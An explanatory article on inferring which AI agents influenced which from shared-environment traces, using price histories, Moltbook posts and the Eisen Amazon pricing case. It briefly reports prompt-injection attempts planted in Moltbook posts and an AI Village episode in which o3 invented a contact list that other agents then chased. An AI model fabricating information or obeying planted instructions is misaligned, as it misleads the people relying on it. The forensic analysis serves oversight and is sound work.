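# Inferring influence between AI agents from the traces they leave in shared environments

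## What a shared environment records and what it leaves out

Many AI agents affect one another without exchanging messages, though investigators usually begin with messages when tracing influence. An AI agent here is a program in which a large language model repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with its tools and reads the result. To affect each other, two agents need only share something that both can read and change, such as a market, a website, a database or a folder of files. One agent influences another when it changes a price, a post or a stored value, and the other reads it and acts differently from how it would otherwise have acted. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, treats a written file as a link between agents, just as it does a message. Inferring influence from a shared environment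 means working out from its history which agents affected which.

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle on one online marketplace, and each uses an agent to set its price. At 10:00 agent A lowers its listed price from €40 to €36. Agent B, which checks the page every few minutes, reads the new price at 10:04 and lists its own kettle at €35.90 at 10:05. Agent A sent no message to anyone, and its owner may not know that agent B exists.

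If A had sent B the new price in a message, some system would normally have logged the call in a call record, with A as sender, B as receiver, the price and the time. Reid and colleagues recommend a format for handoffs between agents that adds fields such as the objective, the delegated task and the relevant context, so that a reviewer can follow a chain of agents without opening every message. Even a complete record proves only that A contacted B, because B may have received the price and ignored it.

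The marketplace instead records two lines, one for each price change. These lines are part of the trace, the time-stamped history of the shared environment. (Engineers also use "trace" for an agent's own log of its inputs, reasoning and tool calls, but here it always means the environment's history.) How much information a trace lacks compared with a call record depends on the kind of environment.

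| | Call record | Price history | Content stream | State history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Sender | Seller's account | Posting account | Account that wrote the value, if the system keeps it |
| To whom | Receiver | Absent | Absent, apart from replies and mentions | Absent, unless the system logs reads |
| What | The message | A number | Text, in the version that survives | Old and new value |
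| When | Time of the call | Time of the change | Time of posting | Time of the write |

Prices give an investigator the least evidence, because a price does not show why it was set. They also change constantly. Reid and colleagues describe commercial systems that reprice against competitors' live prices many times a day. In such a market, nearly every change by one seller comes shortly after a change by another, so closeness in time is weak evidence of influence.

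Text can carry marks of its origin, such as a repeated phrase, a link or a copied error. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Riegler and Gautam, whose assessment Reid and colleagues summarise, found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for any agent that read a post, including 60 duplicate posts from one actor. Posts are listed with their authors but not their readers, and an agent that obeyed may have left only an upvote, or a trace outside the platform. A separate security disclosure found that anyone could edit any post without logging in, so the archived text may differ from what an agent read. Researchers also found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, so accounts that seem to echo one another may have the same operator.

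A state history, meaning the successive versions of a file, document or database entry, usually records every write but seldom any reads. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the list. Messages may have helped spread the belief, since o3 started with a request and the group chat was open throughout. Reid and colleagues say the file system spread it without any messages, which is plausible for the agents that found the file later. The file's history alone would mislead an investigator, because it would show Sonnet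 as the creator and contain nothing about o3, which had invented the list.

### Three questions that need different evidence

An investigator can use the kettle sellers' history to ask whether B responds to A in general, how strongly it responds, and whether A's cut at 10:00 caused B's cut at 10:05. Good evidence on one of these questions can be poor evidence on another.

To establish that B habitually responds to A's price changes, an investigator needs many such changes, a record of what B did after each one and when A did nothing, and some ground for excluding other explanations. Measuring the strength of the response also requires A's changes to vary in size. With a long history, an investigator can be quite certain of a response even if B moves only two cents for each euro A moves, whereas a response of ninety cents can remain in doubt if the history is short.

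Repetition alone does not show what caused a particular event. B may follow A on nine days out of ten, then cut its price on the tenth because its owner ordered a clearance sale. Conversely, the phantom mailing list occurred only once, so no statistics exist for it, but one can still argue that the search would have stopped without the file. The claim that one act brought about one event is a claim about what Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formally define as an actual cause.

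### Forecast, intervention and counterfactual

These questions are all about causes, and a small graph of the kettle market is enough to define the terms. C is the wholesale cost, which both shops pay to the same supplier.

```
      C (wholesale cost)
     / \
    v   v
    A → B
```

An arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the second. The arrow from A to B represents the influence in dispute. C is a confounder, a common cause of both prices, and it can make them move together even if there is no arrow from A to B. B's price may also affect A's next price. The graph can show this feedback if it has a separate A and B for each day, so that every arrow runs forward in time.

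A structural causal model adds equations to the graph. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use, it has four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model explains; one function for each explained variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and its background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the kettles, with every quantity in euros above or below its usual level, the functions could be

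```
C ← U_C
A ← C + U_A
B ← a·A + b·C + U_B
```

where the U's are the background variables, a is B's response to A's price, and b is its response to cost.

In a matching market, a = 0.9 and b = 0, so B follows A and ignores cost. In a shared-cost market, a = 0 and b = 1, so B follows cost and ignores A. The U's are independent and normally distributed, with variance 9 for cost and 1 for A's own term. B's own term has variance 1.9 in the matching market and 1 in the shared-cost market. In both markets, each price has variance 10 and their covariance is 9. A trace that holds only the two prices therefore has the same statistics in either market, however long it runs.

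A forecast uses only those statistics. On a day when A is one euro below its usual level, the best forecast for B is 90 cents below its usual level, and this forecast is equally good in both markets.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. A's owner could lower the price on days picked by coin toss, which removes the arrow from C to A. Pearl writes the resulting distribution of B as P(B | do(A)), to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(B | A). A forced cut of one euro lowers B's price by 90 cents on average in the matching market and does not change it in the shared-cost market. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace monitor its sellers for synchronised price moves, as a sign of collusion, and let such signals trigger automatic halts. Without cost data, such a monitor would halt the shared-cost market as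 readily as the matching one.

A counterfactual question concerns a case that has already happened, whereas questions about interventions typically concern the future (*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, 2026). For example, suppose that on Tuesday A's price was €2 below its usual level and B's was €3 below. In the matching market, A's price accounts for €1.80 of B's €3, so B's own term that day was −€1.20. If A's price had stayed at its usual level and B's own term had been the same, B's price would have been €1.20 below its usual level. In the shared-cost market, it would still have been €3 below.

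The calculations work because the equations are given, and experiments alone may not supply them. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin each day to decide whether shop A runs a promotion, and shop B runs one on half the days whatever A does. B's agent might ignore A and pick its days at random, or it might copy A on a random half of the days and do the opposite on the rest. Both would produce the same frequencies in the experiment. But on a day when both shops ran a promotion, the agent that ignores A would still have run one if A had not, while the agent that sometimes copies A would not have.

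Bareinboim and colleagues prove the general result. They arrange the three kinds of claim in layers, which they match to seeing, doing and imagining. They show that for almost all structural causal models (in a technical sense of "almost all"), data from one layer leave some questions in the layers above it undetermined. Answering those questions requires information from outside the data, and a record of the confounder is often enough. An investigator who knows C, and knows that the graph has no other common causes, can compare days of equal cost. On those days, B still follows A in the matching market but not in the other. Knowing the graph can therefore sometimes, but not always, allow an investigator to answer a question about an intervention from passive observations.

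The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the boundary between the upper two layers, arguing that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports his objection and partly supports it. The objection may well be right about meaning, but the investigator's difficulty with the two promotion-running agents remains, because the experiment that settles what B does on average does not settle what B would have done on Tuesday.

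### Three ways attribution fails

Reid and colleagues define attribution as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents whose actions produced it, and to the people or organisations behind those agents. They describe three ways the search for the responsible agent or step can fail. The record may be incomplete or scattered. It may be complete, but the decisive step may still be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm emerged from many actions that were each reasonable, which they call diffuse causation. In their view, better record-keeping solves the first two problems, but diffuse harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group.

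Inference from traces is most useful where the record is incomplete, but it matters why the entry is missing. Sometimes it is in someone else's log. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that different parties hold the evidence that ties an agent's outward behaviour to its operator, and that the vendor, who has detailed logs, has no efficient way to find the right session from an outsider's report. Its example is this year's intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A procedure for matching report to log would help more there than any statistical test. In the kettle example, no call took place, so there is no log of one. The nearest thing is B's own execution log, which helps only if B's owner stored what the agent read as well as what it did and is willing to share it. The logging that Reid and colleagues recommend would include what the agent read, but a competitor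 has little reason to hand over the log. An investigator is then left with the trace, from which inference can supply the missing link with some degree of confidence, but not B's reasons. Some accuracy is lost, and researchers can measure how much by hiding part of a known record.

A record can be complete and still not make clear which step was decisive, and better records seem unlikely to solve this problem. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models could read the log of a failed task and identify the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred, which takes people considerable effort. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. It scores the agent and the step separately because a guess can name the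 right agent but the wrong step. Such a log has no missing links, so testing whether one agent's past predicts another's next move adds little. The open question is whether the task would have succeeded if a given step had gone differently. Rerunning the task from that step can help answer this, as can a formal analysis of actual causes.

Even when no single step was decisive in causing a harm, a trace can help to establish which agents belonged to the group that produced it. For example, a fourth seller's agent might raise its price whenever at least one of three rivals has done so. If all three have, the fourth price still goes up when any one rival's increase is taken away. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for keeping forensic evidence about multi-agent systems, handles such cases by replaying a recorded run with chosen agents suppressed and estimating how likely the harm is to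 disappear. When agents are redundant, that likelihood is near zero for each one alone. The proposal then compares the effect of suppressing the whole set with the effects of suppressing each agent separately. The resulting measure is close to 1 when no single agent was decisive, and zero or lower when any one of them could have prevented the outcome, as in a chain where every step is necessary. A high value is itself a finding against an operator who spreads one act over many agents so that none appears responsible. But replay requires a system that the investigator can run again, which rules out a marketplace full of other people's agents. With only the trace, the investigator must fit a model and replay that instead, and the answer can be no better than the fitted equations.

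## Stating the claim and preparing the trace

An investigator first writes down the suspected influence as a claim that the trace could contradict. The claim needs a source, a target, a channel through which the target could read the source's acts, a delay and a period. For the kettle sellers, the claim might be: "From 1 to 31 March, changes in shop A's listed price, read on the public product page, changed shop B's listed price within ten minutes." The looser claim that B follows A is hard to contradict, because an investigator who can try many delays and dates will eventually find a combination in which B seems to follow A. The warning sign of such a chance match is a best-fitting delay that changes widely, for example from four minutes in the first half of the month to fifty in the second.

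The period should not span a change in how the agents work. Agents on Moltbook regularly fetch a file of instructions from the site and follow them. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of these files and found that the instructed interval between visits fell from four hours to thirty minutes on 5 February 2026. A single delay estimated across that date would not describe the agents' behavior either before or after the change. Such changes usually appear as a jump in activity across many accounts at once.

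### Who could have acted, and on what information

The next step is to list every agent that could have changed the target. For B's price, that includes the other sellers, the marketplace (through its promotions) and B's owner, who can override B. If the list omits an agent, the analysis will attribute that agent's effect to another agent that acted at about the same time.

Traces omit agents for mundane reasons. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook's first twelve days through its public interface, which returned at most 100 comments per post and did not name voters. Sixteen posts with no recoverable author had drawn over two million upvotes. The researchers labelled their author "unknown" and left them out of the per-account analysis, since treating them as one account's posts would have exaggerated how concentrated attention was. A single crawl can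 reveal missing data when many records sit at the limit, such as posts with exactly 100 comments. A second crawl can reveal much more missing data. Price and colleagues' dataset has 20,040 posts, whereas the one used in *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) has 290,251 for almost the same days.

The investigator must then check that the target could have read the source's change before the target acted. If B's agent had last checked the page at 9:58, A's cut at 10:00 could not have caused a cut by B at 10:05. If nobody logged the reads, the investigator can use the agent's checking schedule, page caches and access rights to limit what B could have read.

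Other agents may also be unable to read a post when it is written. From 25 February, Moltbook kept new posts out of public view until the posting agent solved a maths puzzle, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 66.8% of the following week's posts still pending. In an archive, a pending post looks like any other, so an investigator may wrongly assume that other agents could read it. To test for this mistake, the investigator can use the hidden posts as a placebo. If other agents seem to respond to hidden posts as often as to visible ones, the apparent responses have another cause. Even a comment directly under a post is weak evidence that the commenter read it. The median first comment arrived after 55 seconds, and comments shared almost no vocabulary with the posts above them.

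### Clocks and sampling

Events on one server usually share a clock, but the marketplace's history and B's log may not. If B's log ran six minutes slow, B's cut at 10:05 would appear at 9:59, before the cut it supposedly answered. Impossible sequences, such as a reply timestamped before its post, reveal clock errors. Precise timestamps don't rule out these errors. Lewis found two comments from one Moltbook account 0.0004 seconds apart, but such timestamps probably mark when the server stored the text, which can be well after the agent produced it.

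The sampling interval, or time between successive rows of data, has to be shorter than the agents' reaction time. B reacts within five minutes, so an hourly snapshot puts both cuts in the same row and loses their order. A test that compares successive rows may then miss the influence, because the two series are correlated within rows but hardly at all from one row to the next. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) measured how varied Moltbook agents' writing was each week in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. Weekly figures suit their question of whether output narrows over months, but could not show which of two agents took up a subject first. Keeping the exact event times and choosing the interval afterwards is safest. If the interval is very short, most rows are empty and the test must include many past rows to cover one reaction.

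### Turning the trace into variables

For prices, the usual variable is the change in the logarithm of the price, which treats equal proportional changes equally. A's cut from €40 to €36 becomes ln(36/40) = −0.105, and so does a cut from €400 to €360. A placeholder price, such as €999 for an out-of-stock €40 kettle, produces a change of +3.2, about thirty times the size of A's cut, and one such row can dominate an estimate. A plot of the largest changes will show these placeholder prices.

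Text is harder to prepare. One option is an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a language model so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Lai and colleagues represented each post by 3,072 numbers, but warn that the distance between two posts also reflects genre, length and a model's characteristic phrasing. An embedding can also fail completely. The model that Price and colleagues used did not recognise the lobster emoji, so it gave identical numbers to every post made only of lobsters, however many it contained, and the clustering program then split these 116 posts into two "topics". Different texts with identical embeddings are a sign of this failure.

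A topic indicator is a simpler measure, equal to 1 if a post belongs to a topic and 0 otherwise. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) dropped non-English posts and posts with one-word titles, which cut 122,438 posts to 106,136, and sorted the rest into 150 clusters. That is reasonable for describing a site's main subjects, but in a study of influence the filter deletes possible sources, so an English post that answers a Chinese one will seem to have no source. The investigator can check whether the result holds after restoring the dropped posts or changing the number of clusters.

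For files and databases, the variable should be a change of state, such as a document going from absent to present. Many programs save a file on every run even when nothing has changed, which leaves successive versions with identical contents. Counting those saves as acts makes an idle agent look active.

### An account is not an agent

Every step so far assumes that each account in the trace represents one agent. But one script can run many accounts, several people can post through the same account, and an owner can dictate a post that an agent would not otherwise have written. The most common problem for inference is a shared operator. If a script posts from one account and then from a second, the first account's posts will predict the second's almost perfectly, even though blocking the first would not change what the second posts.

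*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes what looks like such a case. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those Li had collected up to 5 February, and nearly all of their comments with readable timestamps were from that day. At least two of the four commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds. Li concludes that a single operator controlled all four accounts.

The timing supports this, though less firmly than Li suggests. Li assumes that independent accounts arrive at random, but two unrelated scripts working down the same list of new posts would also keep arriving at the same posts close together. A comparison with other fast commenters would be fairer. Li also found that the four accounts' comments varied more than ordinary accounts' comments, and treats this as evidence against a single operator. But comments from different accounts in the group were about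 as similar on average (0.160) as comments from the same account (0.157), as we would expect if all four shared one source of text.

The 32% share is less certain. Li's collection held 11.6% of the site's 3.86 million comments from the fortnight, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a peak of 2.2 million on a single day between 4 and 6 February. If the collection up to 5 February was incomplete, the true share was smaller.

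Ownership records may not reveal when one person controls many agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues linked Moltbook profiles to 106,916 owner accounts on X, found that 99.99% of those accounts controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that the site had no bot farms. But a person can open any number of X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography. The much smaller number of human owners mentioned earlier is also evidence against the conclusion.

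Writing style offers a separate check. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a classifier matched texts to their authors with 89.6% accuracy on Moltbook, against 45.8% on Reddit. An abrupt change in an account's style may therefore mean a new model, a new owner or an intruder. Style is less useful for finding accounts that share an operator, because most Moltbook authors fall into one tight stylistic cluster. Two agents with the same model and default settings can write alike without sharing an owner. If the evidence is still unclear, the investigator can run the analysis twice, once with the suspect accounts merged and once with them separate, and report any difference.

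### Judging accounts by their timing

Li's main aim was to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that people had prompted. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software with a scheduler that wakes an agent at set intervals. Li reasoned that a scheduled agent would post at even intervals and that a person's prompts would make the timing irregular.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Four gaps of 4 hours give a coefficient of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give at least 1.3. Li collected 226,938 posts from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days and could classify the 9,838 accounts with five or more posts.

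| Coefficient of variation | Accounts | Share | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Ambiguous |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

That makes 15.3% of classifiable accounts autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced. Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a lobster religion, and found that none came from an account rated autonomous. This is weak evidence by itself, because Li could rate only four of the six originators from their timing, and four accounts drawn at random from the classifiable ones would include no autonomous account about half the time.

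The thresholds are also hard for an autonomous agent to meet. The scheduler fixes when an agent visits the site, and the agent decides on each visit whether to post. If it posts on a random fraction p of its visits, the coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its visits therefore scores 0.71, which falls in the ambiguous band even though no human is involved. To score below 0.5, it must post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

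### How well the classification stands up

Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so Li compared timing with two other signals that Li says should correlate with human influence. One was wording that suggested promotion, a completed task or a forced display of being an AI. The other was the profile of the owner's X account. Neither was significantly associated with timing (P = 0.20 and P = 0.42, with an effect size of 0.04 for both). Li interprets this to mean that the signals are independent and capture separate dimensions of human involvement.

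A sceptic can reply that the comparison was meant to corroborate the timing measure and did not. Both readings fit the numbers, but the sceptic's seems more natural because Li had predicted a correlation. The fault may lie in the wording test, which was crude keyword matching. In a separate analysis, Li found that topic clusters dominated by autonomous accounts scored higher for natural writing (4.1 against 2.8 on a five-point scale), and counts this as support. But one of the clusters rated wholly human-influenced consists of 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma", which a script could as easily have written.

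That leaves a 44-hour shutdown as the main validation. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li infers that human-run accounts came back first. Li also reports that the autonomous share reached 47.9% in the days after the restart, and explains that scheduled agents resumed before human operators because they didn't need manual reconnection. The two percentages may both be right, since they cover different periods, but the two explanations contradict each other.

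The shutdown can also create the irregularity it is supposed to test. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours before and after a 44-hour interruption. With twenty ordinary gaps and one long one, the mean gap is 5.9 hours and the standard deviation is 8.5, so the coefficient of variation is about 1.4 and the agent counts as human-influenced. With k ordinary gaps, the coefficient is 10√k/(k + 11), which exceeds 1 for every k from 2 to 76. A fourteen-day record has room for only 73 ordinary gaps. The published method removes gaps shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. If the long gap stayed in, an agent posting exactly every four hours could be rated autonomous only if all its posts fell on one side of the shutdown. Accounts that posted before the shutdown and returned within six hours of the restart would mostly look irregular, whoever ran them.

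The timestamps also raise doubt about whether the shutdown was complete and lasted 44 hours. The paper is inconsistent about when it began but consistently dates the restart to 3 February, and a 44-hour closure ending that afternoon would cover all of 2 February. Yet Price and colleagues have 7,899 posts from that day, their highest daily total, and Li's own data include 101 comments that the four prolific accounts made on it. If the closure was shorter or only partial, it distorted the gaps less, but it is also a weaker test.

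Later work supports treating very regular posting as a sign of a scheduler, but not treating irregular posting as a sign of a human. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of their forty-day crawl. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, yet the researchers attribute the pattern to automation because the median gaps were under four minutes and a quarter of all gaps were under a second. Their figures include comments, which Li excluded, so they do not directly overturn Li's, but they do show that software often works in bursts, which score as irregular. The check-in instruction also changed on 5 February, during Li's fourteen days. An agent that posted on every visit, for five days at the old pace and five at the new, would have a coefficient of about 1.2.

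People can also disturb an agent's timing without touching what it writes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes and restarted interrupted sessions by hand, occasionally at a different frequency. Lewis avoids the problem by looking for speeds no person could reach, such as a 601-character comment posted 0.43 seconds after the same account's previous one. That speed proves a program submitted the text, though a person could have written it beforehand.

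Other studies of the site have been more cautious than Li's. Price and colleagues hold that public traces alone cannot establish whether a person, an agent or a plain script runs an account. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) acknowledges that one person may control several agents and that people may imitate agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) limits its findings to agent-like text.

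Even a reliable test for whether an agent runs on a schedule would not show that it is free of human influence. Lai and colleagues kept only the 30,076 agents that ran on a regular schedule, then interviewed or surveyed some of their owners. Those owners had chosen the agents' source material, and some revised it when the output became repetitive. If an owner reads another agent's post and rewrites the instructions in response, the influence passes through a person, but the trace looks much the same as if the agent had reacted on its own. Unless other evidence shows who decided what, the source and target named in a claim about such a site should therefore each be an account together with whoever runs it.

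## Reading a reaction rule directly from a price history

An investigator can sometimes do without statistics when the target follows a fixed rule and the trace is clean enough to show it. The best-known example began in April 2011, when a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the only two new copies cost more than a million dollars each. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he kept reloading the page and comparing the two prices. He had no logs from either seller, only what the page showed.

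### Two sellers and one book

The sellers traded as profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If A is profnath's price, B is bordeebook's and n counts the days, the two rules are

```
A(n) = 0.9983 × B(n−1)
B(n) = 1.270589 × A(n)
```

Putting the first rule into the second gives B(n) = 1.268429 × B(n−1), so both prices rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. If the product of the two constants had been less than 1, the same loop would have driven the prices down.

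Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), a blog post about the episode, gives the opening prices as $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) dates Eisen's observations from 8 to 18 April, which leaves room for ten daily cycles. Starting from bordeebook's opening price, the rules give:

| Cycles | Calculated bordeebook price | Price Eisen reported |
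|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,788,233 | "nearly $2.8 million" |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten cycles, the calculated price differs from the actual price by $41, less than two parts in a million. Nine cycles would have given $18.7 million and eleven $30.1 million, so a single missed day would have been obvious.

### Why this pattern is evidence of influence

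Eisen's first clue was that bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times profnath's on the first day and again after both prices had risen. If bordeebook had chosen its price without looking at profnath's, and the ratio had been equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.2 and 1.3, the chance of repeating the same six decimals would have been one in 100,000. Eisen concluded that at least one seller was reacting to the other, and the pattern held perfectly for another week.

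The order of the price changes shows which seller reacts to which. A fixed ratio alone does not, because a price 1.27 times another is also a price that the other undercuts by 21%. Only one price changed at a time, and each new price was a fixed multiple of one that the other seller had posted hours earlier. A rise in wholesale cost could have pushed both prices up, but it would hardly have reached the two sellers in turn and left a different exact ratio after each seller's change.

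The evidence that bordeebook followed profnath is stronger than the evidence that profnath followed bordeebook. Because bordeebook always multiplied profnath's price by the same constant, a program that raised profnath's price by 26.8429% every day without checking bordeebook's would have produced exactly the same history. The prices alone do not exclude this explanation, but it is very improbable. The program would have needed the right growth rate and the right starting price to land 0.17% below bordeebook every time, and no seller has an obvious reason to run it, whereas slightly undercutting a rival is an ordinary tactic. One day on which bordeebook broke its own rule would have settled the question by showing whether profnath followed.

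Profnath broke its rule on 19 April, when its price fell from about $18.7 million to $106.23. Eisen assumes that somebody had noticed. Bordeebook soon moved to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times profnath's new price. If bordeebook had been tracking a cost or following its own schedule, its price would have kept climbing. The reset was close to an intervention because it set profnath's price in a way that its usual rule never would have.

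### Explanations that survive

One company's software might have set both prices. Harrington (2024) studies competitors that buy their pricing from the same supplier, which may design the algorithm to soften competition among its customers. If such a supplier ran a separate rule for each seller, each price would still have depended on the other, and the supplier would only have been the channel. If it set the two prices jointly, it would have been a common cause and neither seller would have influenced the other. Joint pricing seems unlikely here, because a program working for both sellers would probably not have chosen $23 million for a book with used copies at $35.54. One person might also have owned both accounts, though Eisen noted that they had received more than 8,000 and 125,000 ratings in the past year.

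The target of each rule is uncertain too. Bordeebook's software may have followed profnath by name, or it may have followed the cheapest other new copy. With only two new copies on sale, both rules would have tracked the same price. An investigator therefore cannot say what bordeebook would have done if a third seller had listed a new copy at $80.

Prices also don't show why anyone chose the rules. Eisen thought that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better reputation to attract a buyer, and charged enough extra to buy profnath's copy if someone ordered. Both guesses are reasonable, but the price history would look the same if bordeebook wanted a 27% premium for its reputation. Motive can matter a great deal in law. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), British investigators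 found that online poster sellers had used simple pricing algorithms to carry out a cartel on Amazon. A rule that matches a rival's price leaves the same trace whether its owner adopted it alone or agreed on it with the rival, so evidence of an agreement has to come from other sources.

A rule read from one period may also fail in the next. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up to $237.19 on 23 April. The old rules, restarted from $106.23, would not have produced $237.19 for either seller. The nearest prices they give are about $217 and $275, so somebody had probably changed a constant or reset a price again.

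### Detecting followers across a marketplace

Eisen found the constants by eye, but an investigator with many products can use a program to search for them. Each time the target's price changes, the program calculates the ratio of the new price to each rival's price at that moment, and the difference between the two. A fixed rule shows up as one ratio or difference that recurs far more often than nearby values. Repeating the search with rivals' prices from a different month shows roughly how often such matches arise by chance.

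A looser method also detects sellers who follow a rival without an exact formula. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, collected prices for 1,641 best-selling products over twelve weeks in 2014 and six weeks in 2015. They first crawled five products every minute for three days and found that 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous one. Most of these were probably old prices that reappeared briefly while Amazon's servers updated, so the researchers chose to crawl every 25 minutes.

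For each seller of each product, the researchers compared the seller's prices with three target prices: the lowest price, the second-lowest price and Amazon's own price, all excluding the seller's own offer. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each price with its rank and measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. They flagged a seller when the correlation was at least 0.7, with a p-value of at most 0.05, and the seller had changed the price at least 20 times. This identified 543 sellers, which was 2.4% of all sellers but 38% of those who had changed some price at least 20 times. Requiring only ten changes raised the total to 918. The researchers had no list of sellers who used pricing software, so they could not measure how many they had wrongly flagged or missed.

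Chen and colleagues claimed only that these sellers were probably using software. As evidence of who influenced whom, the correlation is much weaker than Eisen's constants:

- Two sellers who each raise their prices steadily for their own reasons have a rank correlation of 1.
- In the shared-cost kettle market described earlier, where B ignores A completely, the rank correlation between the two prices is about 0.89.
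- If A sets prices by hand and B's software copies them within minutes, both sellers pass the test, because the correlation is the same in either direction.

The price charts in the study are better evidence because they show the order of moves. In one, a seller repeatedly matches whichever of four rivals is cheapest. In another, Amazon appears to match the lowest price when that price is above about $9 and to charge slightly more when it is below. A single correlation would not show this change of rule. Chen and colleagues published their data and code, so others can look for such patterns in the same prices.

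Later researchers have used the method more loosely. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied about 2 million Amazon products. They counted a seller as algorithmic if its price had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the average price in its market, which classified 31.1% of sellers as algorithmic on average. Products that share costs or seasonal demand could easily pass that threshold. The data contain more than a million observations a day, or roughly one price every two days for the average product, so they would rarely show one seller responding to another within minutes. Zhao and Berman used the measure as an index of algorithm use for comparing markets, and their result was robust to other thresholds, but the measure does not identify which sellers follow others.

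"Resetting" strategies, in which software regularly raises a price to encourage rivals to follow, leave a more distinctive pattern. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that rivals often did follow, producing repeated price cycles. Even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool, cycling was relatively rare, so a search for cycles will miss most automated sellers. The Sling, a competition-policy publication, points out that a price that changes every 15 minutes suggests software, but the interval does not show which rival the software is watching.

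### Where the exact signature disappears

Eisen could read the constants to six decimals partly because one cent is a negligible fraction of a price like $3.5 million. At $106.23 and $134.97, rounding to the cent means that the ratio could lie anywhere between 1.27050 and 1.27059. For the kettle sellers, if B responds to A's €36 with €35.90, B could be subtracting ten cents or multiplying by 0.9972. To tell the two rules apart, the investigator has to wait until A's price is, say, €30, when the first rule gives €29.90 and the second €29.92. Many shops also end every price in .99, so many different prices from A produce the same reply from B. Across a €2 range, a cent-by-cent rule has 200 possible replies but a .99 rule has only two, so each match with a .99 rule is far weaker evidence.

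Delays make it uncertain which price the target was answering. Suppose A changes its price every ten minutes and B replies after a random wait of up to six hours. B could then be answering any of 36 prices. If those prices vary over a €2 range, B has up to an 18% chance of being exactly ten cents below one of them by accident. Some delays come from the marketplace. *Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (Bramante, 2024) describes an experiment, run with three co-authors, in which two accounts followed known rules on a real marketplace. One account always undercut the cheapest rival, and the other kept lowering its price by slightly more, which should have won it the prominent default offer about 95.5% of the time. It won 86.5% of the time, mainly because the price updates arrived at uneven intervals.

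The same experiment shows how a third seller can disrupt a simple rule. The researchers kept their prices below everyone else's, but a professional seller unexpectedly dropped its price to 2.50. The undercutting account then followed that seller to 2.48 and ignored the account it had been tracking. An investigator comparing only the original two accounts would have thought the rule had failed.

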